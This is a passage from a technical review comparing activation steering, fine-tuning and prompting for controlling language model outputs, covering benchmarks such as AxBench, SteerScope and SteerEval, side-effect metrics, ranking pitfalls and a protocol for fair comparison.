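The weights w and b determine how strongly to steer each token. If h·w + b is 3 for one token and −1 for the next, PSR steers the first by 3αv and does not steer the second. The training examples can be limited to responses in which the prompt worked, so PSR could in principle outperform the prompt it imitates. One version, S-PSR, steers at a single layer, and another, A-PSR, steers at all layers. The researchers report that their best versions compare favourably with prompting on *AxBench* and on steering toward personas.

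### Counting more side effects

A response can get full marks on *AxBench* while the same steering makes the model worse at maths or easier to jailbreak. Yang and colleagues built SteerScope, released in October 2026, to measure such costs. It compares 23 methods on the same two Gemma models and 500 concepts, with 15 metrics. One measures how strongly the concept appears, and three cover training data and transfer between languages. The other 11 measure side effects:

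- instruction relevance and fluency, which an LLM judge grades
- general knowledge, language understanding, maths and following exact instructions
- truthfulness and two measures of social bias
- compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones

For each of these 11, Yang and colleagues divide the loss by the range of the metric, then average the results:

composite side effect = average of (loss / range)

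Suppose steering lowers the instruction grade from 2.0 to 1.6 on a 0-to-2 scale, lowers knowledge-test accuracy by 5 percentage points, and changes nothing else. The composite is (0.2 + 0.05)/11, or about 0.02. An improvement counts as a negative loss, so it can offset losses on other measures.

Yang and colleagues then plot the composite against the strength of the concept at every steering factor. For most methods, side effects grow as the concept gets stronger. No activation method beat prompting outright on either model, meaning that none, at any factor, expressed the concept more strongly than prompting did with a smaller composite.

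A-PSR, however, raised the concept grade by 1.20 points on the 2B model and 1.30 on the 9B model, more than the prompt did, with composite side effects of 0.11 and 0.12. Someone who needs a stronger effect than the prompt gives might accept those side effects. Methods that don't train the vector, such as difference in means and SAE features, generally had worse trade-offs than both prompting and the trained methods.

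The wording of the prompt also matters. A language model wrote the main prompts, tailoring one to each concept. A second baseline used a single template that told the model to include the concept even if the answer made no sense. In tests on English requests with the 9B model, the template raised the concept grade by 1.45 points, more than either the tailored prompt (1.08) or A-PSR (1.41). It also lowered the instruction grade by 0.51, compared with 0.04 for the tailored prompt and 0.20 for A-PSR.

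### Which parts of the composite favour prompting?

Prompting's clearest advantage is in instruction relevance. In those English tests on the 2B model, the tailored prompt lowered the instruction grade by 0.11 points, while A-PSR lowered it by 0.48 and FLAS by 0.67. The prompt also did little harm to fluency, lowering that grade by 0.01 on the 2B model and 0.04 on the 9B model, compared with 0.07 and 0.10 for A-PSR.

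However, losses in instruction relevance and fluency explain only a small part of A-PSR's composite. They contribute about 0.014 of the 0.12 total on the 9B model and about 0.025 of the 0.11 total on the 2B model. These figures are rough because the English tests used only 50 concepts, but most of the measured damage must come from the tests of ability, truthfulness, bias and safety.

Yang and colleagues note that other methods sometimes do better than prompting on particular abilities, and that weak steering can even improve a score. To see whether prompting's overall result depended on weighting the metrics equally, they recalculated the composite with a million random sets of weights. When every set of weights was equally likely, 99.8 per cent of the sets on the 2B model and 99.9 per cent on the 9B model left no method beating prompting outright. When most of the weight fell on a few metrics,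 the figures dropped to 88.6 and 92.1 per cent. So a developer who cares about only one or two side effects might find a method that beats prompting.

### Training data and other languages

The ranking also depends on how many training examples are available. Yang and colleagues define sample efficiency as the share of a method's full gain that it achieves with fewer examples:

sample efficiency = gain with n examples / gain with all 144

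With few examples, *HyperSteer* and difference in means kept a relatively large share of their gains in *AxBench* score over the unsteered model, while A-PSR, FLAS, LoRA and ReFT-r1 needed more examples. But a method that keeps a larger share of its gain can still have a smaller effect. If difference in means kept 80 per cent of a gain of 0.35 and A-PSR kept half of a gain of 1.18, A-PSR's remaining gain would be about twice as large.

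For transfer between languages, they keep the vector and the steering factor the same and change the language of the request:

retention = average gain in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish / gain in English

Because each gain is relative to the unsteered model in the same language, the measure doesn't penalise a method for the model's weaker Korean.

The table gives the gains with all 144 examples (English requests), the gains with only 24, and retention.

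| Method | 2B, 144 examples | 2B, 24 examples | 2B, retention | 9B, 144 examples | 9B, 24 examples | 9B, retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored prompt | 0.84 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.06 | 0.95 |
| A-PSR | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.92 | 1.18 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| LoReFT | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| LoRA | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.09 | 0.94 |
| RePS | 0.63 | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
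| FLAS | 0.62 | 0.05 | 0.43 | 0.85 | 0.17 | 0.70 |
| *HyperSteer* | 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Difference in means | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.88 |

The prompt uses no training examples, so its gain differs between the two tests only because they used different requests and settings. That difference is about 0.05, so similar differences in the other rows mean little. A-PSR's gain falls by much more. On both models, A-PSR beats the prompt when trained on 144 examples but loses to it when trained on 24.

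FLAS ranks well below prompting in Yang and colleagues' comparison, although it won in Jin and colleagues' tests. A likely reason is that Yang and colleagues trained it on 500 concepts instead of 16,000. In Jin and colleagues' tests, it overtook prompting only when trained on more than 500.

In languages other than English, most methods still produced the concept but did more damage to the rest of the answer. On the 2B model, RePS raised the concept grade by 0.92 in English and 0.89 in the other languages. But it lowered the instruction grade by 0.48 in English and 0.82 in the other languages, and the fluency grade by 0.17 and 0.43, so its overall gain in the other languages was only 57 per cent of its gain in English.

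### Broad targets and exact words

*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the ranking of methods depends on how specific the target is. Its benchmark, SteerEval, has 72 targets covering personality, sentiment and features of language, at three levels of detail. For example, at the first level a model must express autonomy, at the second it must do so through self-directed choices, and at the third it must use the word "self-authored".

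The study compared prompts with steering vectors on Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-4.1 mini gave the same three kinds of grade as in *AxBench*, but on a scale from 0 to 4. The table averages the combined scores over the three models and the three subjects.

| Method | What to express | How to express it | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.99 | 1.02 | 0.07 |
| Prompt | 2.85 | 3.06 | 2.98 |
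| Prompt with three examples | 3.14 | 3.36 | 3.20 |
| Difference in means | 2.79 | 2.80 | 0.13 |
| RePS | 2.89 | 2.75 | 1.31 |

On the broadest targets, both vectors did about as well as a prompt without examples. On exact wording, difference in means had almost no effect, and RePS scored less than half as high as either prompt. A prompt can quote the required word, while a vector has to make one rare word likely in the right place. Making the vectors stronger didn't solve this, and the concept grade often stayed low even at strengths that degraded the text.

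Xu and colleagues suggest that this helps explain prompting's lead on *AxBench*, where many concepts are narrow because they come from SAE descriptions. Another possible explanation is the training data. SteerEval builds its vectors from pairs of answers to the same question, while Wu and colleagues took their examples with and without the concept from different requests. SteerScope partly tests this explanation by combining *AxBench* concepts with paired answers. Difference in means still did badly there, so paired data alone doesn't account for the method's good results on SteerEval.

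The choice of test questions may also affect the results. Xu and colleagues wrote questions on subjects related to each target, and the unsteered models already scored about 1 out of 4 on the two broader levels. In *AxBench*, the prompt can be unrelated to the target, so a method may have to make the model mention the Golden Gate Bridge in a bread recipe.

### Prompts and vectors for summaries

Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, compared prompts and difference-in-means vectors on a more practical task, summarising chats, news articles and scientific papers. They tried to control the topic, sentiment, readability and toxicity of summaries from 13 models with 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters. They scored each attribute with classifiers and other automatic measures, and used separate measures for summary quality.

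Steering usually gave stronger control on small models, while the two methods were about equal on large ones. These are the average sentiment scores for news summaries by the smallest Llama model, where higher means more positive:

| Method | Sentiment | Change from neutral prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral prompt | −0.08 | – |
| Prompt for a positive tone | 0.27 | +0.35 |
| Steering factor of 1 | 0.20 | +0.28 |
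| Steering factor of 2 | 0.79 | +0.87 |

The vector had slightly less effect than the prompt at a factor of 1 and much more at 2, but strong steering lowered the quality of the summaries. In tests with the 8-billion-weight Llama model, steering barely changed how close the summaries were to the human-written ones up to a factor of 1.5, then made them worse. Models steered toward a positive tone sometimes added happy events that were not in the article, and at still higher strengths they repeated words associated with the target. Prompting had almost no effect on quality.

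Neither prompting nor steering won on every attribute. On the same small model, prompting was better at making summaries more complex, and the two were about equal at simplifying them. Only strong steering made the summaries toxic, and it also damaged the text. The models' safety training probably explains why prompting and weaker steering didn't produce toxic summaries.

Using a prompt and a steering vector together gave the best results. With Gemma-3-12B, the combination changed the sentiment score by about 0.5 at a steering factor of 0.5, while the vector alone needed a factor of about 1.5 for the same change. Too high a factor still ruined the text, sometimes more than it did with the vector alone. Developers with access to the activations may therefore get better results by adding a weak vector to a good prompt than by using either alone.

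### Ratings of steering and fine-tuning

Fewer papers test other methods directly against fine-tuning. *AxBench* and SteerScope do, but both restrict full fine-tuning to 20 concepts. Ostermann and colleagues made a broader comparison in April 2026. They rated prompting, full fine-tuning, parameter-efficient forms such as LoRA, and three kinds of steering on eight criteria, including reliability, generalisation, specificity and the amount of data required.

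They rate steering well for specificity, efficiency and how easily it can be undone. Full fine-tuning reliably improves the target task but needs more data and computing power, and may cause the model to lose other abilities. Prompting needs few resources, but they find mixed evidence on how reliable it is and how well it generalises. They recommend fine-tuning for broad, permanent changes, prompting for quick, task-specific changes, and steering for local or temporary changes.

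These ratings come from published studies rather than new experiments, and Ostermann and colleagues call them "indicative rather than definitive". A plus means studies commonly demonstrate a strength, so a method can look better than it is if nobody has tested its weaknesses. The good rating for specificity is hard to reconcile with SteerScope, where stronger steering generally had larger side effects. The advice on when to use each method is reasonable but isn't evidence that one method outperforms another.

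### Where the studies agree

The most consistent result across the experiments is that a well-written prompt does little damage to the rest of the answer. In most experiments, the best trained steering methods also work better than difference in means, though some trained methods do worse. Results conflict on whether a trained method can beat a prompt overall. The last two columns of the table mark these points.

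| Study | What it compared | Main result | Prompting best overall? | Training beats difference in means? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Prompts, fine-tuning and vectors on 500 concepts | Prompting led clearly on the 9B model but not the 2B model | Yes | Of the trained vectors, only ReFT-r1 did |
| *Steering LLMs?* | Relabelled SAE features and prompts | SAE features came close to LoRA's earlier score | Yes | Not tested |
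| Wu, Yu and colleagues | RePS and prompts | RePS narrowed the gap | Yes | Yes |
| *HyperSteer* | Generated vectors and prompts | Narrow win on training concepts, clear loss on new ones | Only on new concepts | Yes |
| Jin and colleagues | FLAS and earlier methods | FLAS won on both models, narrowly on new concepts for 9B | No | Yes |
| *Steer Like the LLM* | PSR, constant vectors and prompts | PSR compared favourably with prompts on *AxBench* | No, on *AxBench* | Yes |
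| Yang and colleagues | 23 methods, with 11 side effects | A-PSR was stronger than the prompt but did more damage | No method beat it outright | Usually |
| Xu and colleagues | Prompts and vectors at three levels of detail | About equal on broad targets, far apart on exact wording | Yes | Mainly for exact wording |
| Braun and colleagues | Prompts, vectors and both together on summaries | The combination worked best | For quality, not for control | Not tested |
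| Ostermann and colleagues | Ratings based on published studies | Each method suits different uses | No ranking | No ranking |

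## Can the methods be ranked fairly?

Studies disagree about whether a trained steering method can beat a prompt, partly because researchers set up their tests differently. Choices such as how many settings to try or which targets to include can move a method several places in the ranking.

### How many tries does each method get?

In *AxBench*, Wu and colleagues used five instructions to choose the best of 14 steering factors for each concept, then tested that factor on five other instructions. For prompting and fine-tuning, they scored one response to each test instruction.

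The separate test instructions prevent selection bias, which arises because the best of several noisy results is usually inflated by luck. Suppose a vector works equally well at all 14 factors, with a true average score of 0.5, and single-response scores have a standard deviation of 0.8. An average over five responses then has a standard error of 0.36. The highest of 14 such averages will be about 0.6 too high on average, so the vector will appear to score about 1.1. An equally good prompt tested only once will score 0.5 on average. If researchers test the chosen factor on new instructions, the vector's expected score falls back to 0.5.

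In SteerScope, Yang and colleagues use the evaluation set to choose one factor for each method, and they acknowledge that this may make the results somewhat optimistic. However, they average over 500 concepts with ten instructions each, which makes the effect of chance much smaller. Under the same assumptions, these 5,000 responses per factor would reduce the overestimate from 0.6 to about 0.02.

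Testing on new instructions removes the inflated score but doesn't correct a bad choice of factor. If one factor truly averages 0.6 and another 0.5, comparing five responses from each would favour the worse one about 42 per cent of the time. *AxBench* may therefore underrate methods that have a steering factor. SteerScope chooses its factor more precisely, but a single factor can't suit every concept when the best strength varies between concepts.

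Trying 14 factors is still an advantage over trying one prompt if some factors work better than others. Neither study gave prompting the same chance, which researchers could do by writing 14 prompts for each concept and choosing among them with the same five instructions.

### Training settings and layers

Trained methods also have settings to tune, such as the learning rate and the number of training rounds. Wu, Yu and colleagues did 72 training runs for each combination of method and training objective on the two smaller Gemma models, and 168 on the two larger ones. This gave their own objective, RePS, and the ordinary language-modelling objective an equal chance within their study. But they copied the scores for older methods such as ReFT-r1 from *AxBench*, so those methods didn't benefit from the new search.

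A method can rank low because it was implemented poorly. The supervised steering vector came last in *AxBench*, with an average score of 0.026. Wu, Yu and colleagues trained a steering vector for the same models and layers with the same type of objective, but varied the steering factor during training and searched for good settings. Their version averaged 0.650, which would have put it above LoRA and ReFT-r1 in *AxBench*. The two versions also differ in other details, so the search alone may not explain the gain.

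The choice of layer also affects the ranking. On the 2B model, the RePS vector beat prompting at layer 10, by 0.756 to 0.698, but lost at layer 20, by 0.606 to 0.731. Yang and colleagues steer at layer 20 in both of their models because the developers of *HyperSteer*, FLAS and S-PSR had used that layer. This may favour those three methods over difference in means, which scored 0.297 at layer 10 of the 2B model in *AxBench* but 0.178 at layer 20. A-PSR avoids the problem by steering at every layer.

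Using the same relative depth in every model wouldn't solve this. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, the best layers were 35 to 52 per cent of the way through two Llama models and a Mistral model, but 63 to 70 per cent of the way through Qwen2.5-7B.

### Who writes the prompt, and who grades the result?

DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model than either Gemma, wrote SteerScope's tailored prompts, which gives prompting an advantage over what an ordinary user might achieve alone. The other methods also benefit from DeepSeek-V3.2, because it wrote their training examples and the prompts that A-PSR learns to imitate.

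Prompting's rank can depend on which prompts are used. In the English tests on the 2B model, replacing the tailored prompts with a fixed template reduces the gain in the *AxBench* score from 0.84 to 0.60 and moves prompting from third place to sixth (leaving out full fine-tuning, which Yang and colleagues tested on fewer concepts). On the 9B model, prompting comes second with either version.

Using the same judge for tuning and testing tends to favour methods with many settings. Suppose the judge wrongly scores some garbled text as expressing the target concept. Tuning will then tend to select a factor that produces such text, and the judge will repeat the error on new test instructions. Testing with a different judge might avoid the error. An untuned prompt doesn't get this advantage because it wasn't selected using the judge's scores.

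### Which targets are on the list?

Many *AxBench* concepts are narrow because they come from SAE descriptions. A list of personality traits could produce a different winner.

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, compared steering and prompting on 50 behaviours in five categories, using Llama 3.1 8B. Their prompts simply told the model who it was and then asked a question. Their vectors were differences in means. GPT-4.1 graded how strongly each answer showed the target, from 0 to 100. These are the averages for four of the categories:

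| Targets | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Steering scored slightly higher in two categories and much lower in the other two. Bas and Novak suggest that a vector can strengthen a tendency the model already has but can't supply the knowledge needed to imitate a particular person. On a benchmark consisting of personality traits and public figures, steering would have the higher average only if traits made up more than about 93 per cent of the items.

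These scores measure only the target. Across all trials, steering averaged 44.0 for relevance and 49.3 for coherence. Prompting averaged 78.6 and 82.4 for relevance on two models, and about 88 for coherence. The steering averages may include trials with factors that were far too strong, so they may understate what a well-chosen factor could achieve. Still, steering's narrow wins on personality and misalignment might disappear if the score included relevance and coherence.

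### Data, computation and access

Yang and colleagues' tests with fewer training examples may exaggerate how much data some methods need. The researchers chose each steering factor using all the data and kept it when they reduced the number of examples. But when Bas and Novak built vectors for a vegan persona, the best factor was lower with fewer examples. Part of the drop in performance in Yang and colleagues' tests may therefore come from steering too strongly. This problem doesn't affect LoRA or LoReFT, which had only one strength setting.

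Memory use is seldom a good reason to prefer one method. The model stores numbers for each token in a text, so a prompt's share of this memory equals its share of the text. A 100-token prompt takes about 2.4 per cent in a text of 4,096 tokens, but about 20 per cent in a text of 512. By the calculations in *On representation steering*, a steering vector takes about 0.02 per cent and a LoRA correction of rank 8 about 0.39 per cent. The difference could matter to a company that processes millions of short messages, but it hardly matters in long conversations.

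These figures don't include the work of preparing a method. Someone has to collect examples, train a vector, store it and add it to the software that runs the model. This is little work per user if millions of people use the vector, but it may not be worthwhile for a single task.

Which methods belong in the ranking depends on what access the user has to the model. A person who can only send text to a model can't use A-PSR, even if it scores best. *Steer Like the LLM* describes training A-PSR to imitate a working prompt, so anyone who can train it already has that prompt and has to decide whether the improvement justifies the extra work. The categories in the toolkit by Miehling and colleagues would allow separate rankings for people who can change only the input and for those who can also change the weights, the activations or the way the program picks tokens.

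### How weights can reverse the order

Even under identical test conditions, the ranking can depend on how much weight researchers give to side effects. In Yang and colleagues' English results for the 2B model, A-PSR raised the concept grade by 1.312 points and lowered the instruction and fluency grades by a combined 0.552. The tailored prompts raised the concept grade less, by 0.957, but lowered the other two by a combined total of only 0.125.

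One simple way to combine these results is:

net score = concept gain − w × (instruction loss + fluency loss)

The weight w determines how much a lost point counts. With w = 1, losing a point of fluency cancels out gaining a point for the concept, while with w = 0.5 it cancels out only half a point.

| Weight on losses | A-PSR, 2B | Prompting, 2B | A-PSR, 9B | Prompting, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
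| 0 | **1.312** | 0.957 | **1.410** | 1.084 |
| 0.5 | **1.036** | 0.895 | **1.259** | 1.044 |
| 1 | 0.760 | **0.832** | **1.108** | 1.004 |
| 1.5 | 0.484 | **0.770** | 0.957 | **0.964** |

On the 2B model, the order flips where A-PSR's extra gain equals its extra loss:

w = (1.312 − 0.957) / (0.552 − 0.125) = 0.83

On the 9B model, the order flips at about 1.47. At full weight, prompting therefore wins on the 2B model and A-PSR wins on the 9B model. Prompting's lead on the 2B model is also small. The two methods would have tied at full weight if A-PSR's average instruction grade had been 0.072 higher. These results come from 50 concepts, so the exact points where the order flips are uncertain.

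A-PSR ranks first on both models by the harmonic mean used in *AxBench*. A response that omits the concept scores zero, so this measure favours a method that gets the concept into more responses, even if some of them become less relevant.

None of these weights is correct for every use. A game developer might accept some irrelevant replies from a character who must always talk like a pirate. A bank that wants a formal assistant would probably care much more about whether it answers the question.

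### Comparing methods without weights

Researchers can avoid choosing weights by looking for dominance. One method dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one.

In the same English results on the 2B model, the tailored prompt does better than the RePS vector on all three grades, so it ranks higher however someone weights them. It raises the concept grade by more (0.957 against 0.919), and it lowers the instruction grade (0.111 against 0.479) and the fluency grade (0.014 against 0.169) by less.

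Many other pairs stay unranked. A-PSR has a stronger effect than the prompt but does more damage, so neither dominates the other. Of the 13 methods that raised the *AxBench* score by at least 0.1, four are not dominated by any other: the tailored prompt, LoRA, LoReFT and A-PSR. Dominance can't rank these four against each other.

Checking for dominance also doesn't rule out every method that is nearly useless. ODESteer, which moves activations in several small steps, raised the concept grade by only 0.041 and lowered fluency by 0.169. But the prompt doesn't dominate ODESteer, because ODESteer lowered the instruction grade by less (0.083, compared with 0.111 for the prompt).

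Adding measures makes dominance harder to establish. Suppose one method is truly better on 12 measures, but each measurement has an independent 10 per cent chance of showing the wrong order. The better method will win on all 12 only 28 per cent of the time (0.9¹²). In practice, methods also rank differently on different side effects. In SteerScope, the ranking by refusals of harmless requests correlated weakly or negatively with most of the other rankings.

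Yang and colleagues reduce the problem to two measures by averaging the 11 side effects, which again requires weights. They tested a million random sets of weights, which varied the importance of the side effects relative to one another but not relative to the concept. The test therefore supports their claim that other methods seldom beat prompting on both measures at once, but it can't establish that prompting is the best choice.

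### Whole trade-off curves

Comparing two methods at one setting each can also mislead, even if one dominates the other, because a different steering factor might change the result. A trade-off curve shows the target effect and the damage at every factor tested.

Suppose vectors A and B can both raise the concept grade by 0.8 or 1.2, depending on the factor. At a gain of 0.8, A causes a loss of 0.15 and B a loss of 0.05. At a gain of 1.2, A causes a loss of 0.40 and B a loss of 0.60. If the losses increase linearly between these points, they are equal at a gain of about 0.93. B is better for gentle steering and A for strong steering, so no single ranking describes both uses.

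Someone who knows how strong the effect must be can compare the damage each method does at that strength. Zhou and colleagues do this for diffusion models by comparing the loss of text quality at equal levels of control. This is fairer than comparing one method at a weak setting with another at an extreme one.

*AxBench* plots concept grades against instruction grades for the methods with a steering factor. ReFT-r1 had the highest concept grade at any given instruction grade, so its lead doesn't depend on a favourable choice of factor. However, the curves leave out fluency.

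Curves can also reveal settings that nobody should use. Miehling and colleagues used their toolkit to test PASTA, which increases a model's attention to chosen parts of the prompt, on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Beyond a strength of about 10 to 15, both instruction following and response quality got worse, so a moderate setting is better than the stronger ones on both measures.

A prompt normally appears as a single point on such a chart. Researchers could add more points by trying several wordings or by using classifier-free guidance to vary the strength of the instruction.

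### When someone has to choose one method

A developer can't deploy a chart of unranked methods. One solution is to set limits on the damage before looking at the results, then choose the strongest setting that meets them. Applied to the English results on the 2B model, three reasonable rules give three different winners:

- If the instruction grade may fall by at most 0.2 points, the tailored prompt has the strongest effect.
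- If the instruction grade may fall by up to 0.5 points, A-PSR has the strongest effect.
- If the concept grade must rise by at least 1 point, LoRA has the smallest combined loss in instruction following and fluency.

Setting a limit still requires a judgment about what matters, but people may find a limit easier to justify than a weight. A bank can decide how often its assistant may fail to address the question without deciding how much formality matters in comparison.

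Selection bias can also arise here, because the strongest setting that appears to meet a limit may have met it by luck. *How Far Can You Steer?* guarded against this by fixing each setting and then testing it on new data. The average effect on behaviour barely changed, from 0.125 to 0.124, but most of the settings chosen under the strictest limit, a 1-point loss of accuracy, no longer met it. Side effects therefore need to be measured on new data, just as the target behaviour does.

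### Do the results carry over to stronger models?

Most of this evidence comes from small open models. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of work on steering through activations, found that most models in this research had 3 to 10 billion parameters. None of the comparisons between prompting and trained steering methods includes a leading commercial model of late 2026.

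Wu, Yu and colleagues provide some of the best evidence about model size, because they tested models of up to 27 billion parameters. The table gives *AxBench* scores for prompts and for three kinds of intervention trained with RePS. The scores for the 2B and 9B models are from layer 20.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.486 | 1.547 |
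| Steering vector | 0.606 | 0.892 | 1.230 | 1.269 |
| LoRA | 0.793 | 0.631 | 0.950 | 0.982 |
| LoReFT | 0.805 | 0.757 | 0.651 | 0.436 |

LoRA and LoReFT beat prompting on the smallest model but fell far behind it on the larger ones. The vector scored 82 to 83 per cent as high as the prompt on all four models. A ranking from the 2B model would therefore have wrongly placed LoRA and LoReFT above prompting on the 27B model, though it would have been about right for the vector.

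The columns differ in more than model size. The two larger models belong to a newer generation, and Wu, Yu and colleagues tested them on fewer concepts and let them write up to 768 tokens instead of 128. They also suggest that a more thorough search for training settings might improve LoRA and LoReFT. Their results are good evidence that rankings can change between models, but weaker evidence that size causes the change.

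Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, tested difference-in-means vectors on models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They measured how much steering changed the choice between refusing and helping on multiple-choice questions. The largest effect shrank with size, and they fitted this curve, where x is the number of parameters in billions:

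y = 0.081 + 2.4e^(−0.42x)

The curve gives an effect of about 0.21 for the smallest model, 0.09 for the middle one and 0.08 for the largest, so almost all of the fall is between 7 and 13 billion parameters. The curve has three adjustable numbers and was fitted to only three models, so the close fit is little evidence about other sizes. A larger model might also respond normally to a stronger vector, and Ali and colleagues don't report a search over steering factors. They also had no prompting baseline, so their results can't show whether the gap between the methods grows.

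Steering can still have measurable effects on larger models. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) tested AUSteer, which changes selected components of the activations, on Qwen3-30B-A3B and a compressed version of Llama-3.3-70B. Accuracy on three question-answering tests rose by 0.6 to 4.4 percentage points, mostly by 1 to 3. These tests didn't compare AUSteer with prompting. AUSteer also had almost no effect on the concept grade in SteerScope, so a method that improves answers may not be good at adding a topic.

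In the summarisation tests by Braun and colleagues, steering also lost its advantage over prompting on the larger models. Together with the Gemma results, this makes it plausible that prompting does relatively better as models get better at following instructions. But the gap does not necessarily keep growing, since the vector kept pace with the prompt from 2 to 27 billion parameters.

Testing this on the strongest closed models would require their developers' cooperation, because outsiders can send prompts but usually can't change activations. The tests would also need longer outputs. Wu and colleagues stopped steered responses at 128 tokens. Yang and colleagues used the same limit when grading concepts, relevance and fluency, and allowed at most 1,024 tokens in their other tests. Neither study's outputs were long enough to show whether a vector remains safe over many thousands of tokens.

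### A protocol for a fair comparison

A fair comparison could follow these steps:

1. Choose the models, targets and requests to match the intended use. Report different kinds of target separately.
2. State what access, training data and computation each method needs. Compare methods that the same user could actually choose between.
3. Give each method a similar tuning budget. If a vector gets 14 factors, give prompting 14 wordings, and let each method use a layer that suits it.
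4. Set the limits on side effects, or the weights, before seeing the test results.
5. Tune on one set of requests, then fix every setting and test it once on another. Use a different judge for the test and have people check a sample of the outputs.
6. Include the unsteered model and a random steering direction as baselines. Publish the full trade-off curves, the separate side effects and the share of inputs on which each method backfires.
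7. Repeat the test with new training examples and on at least one much larger model. If the order changes, report a separate ranking for each condition.
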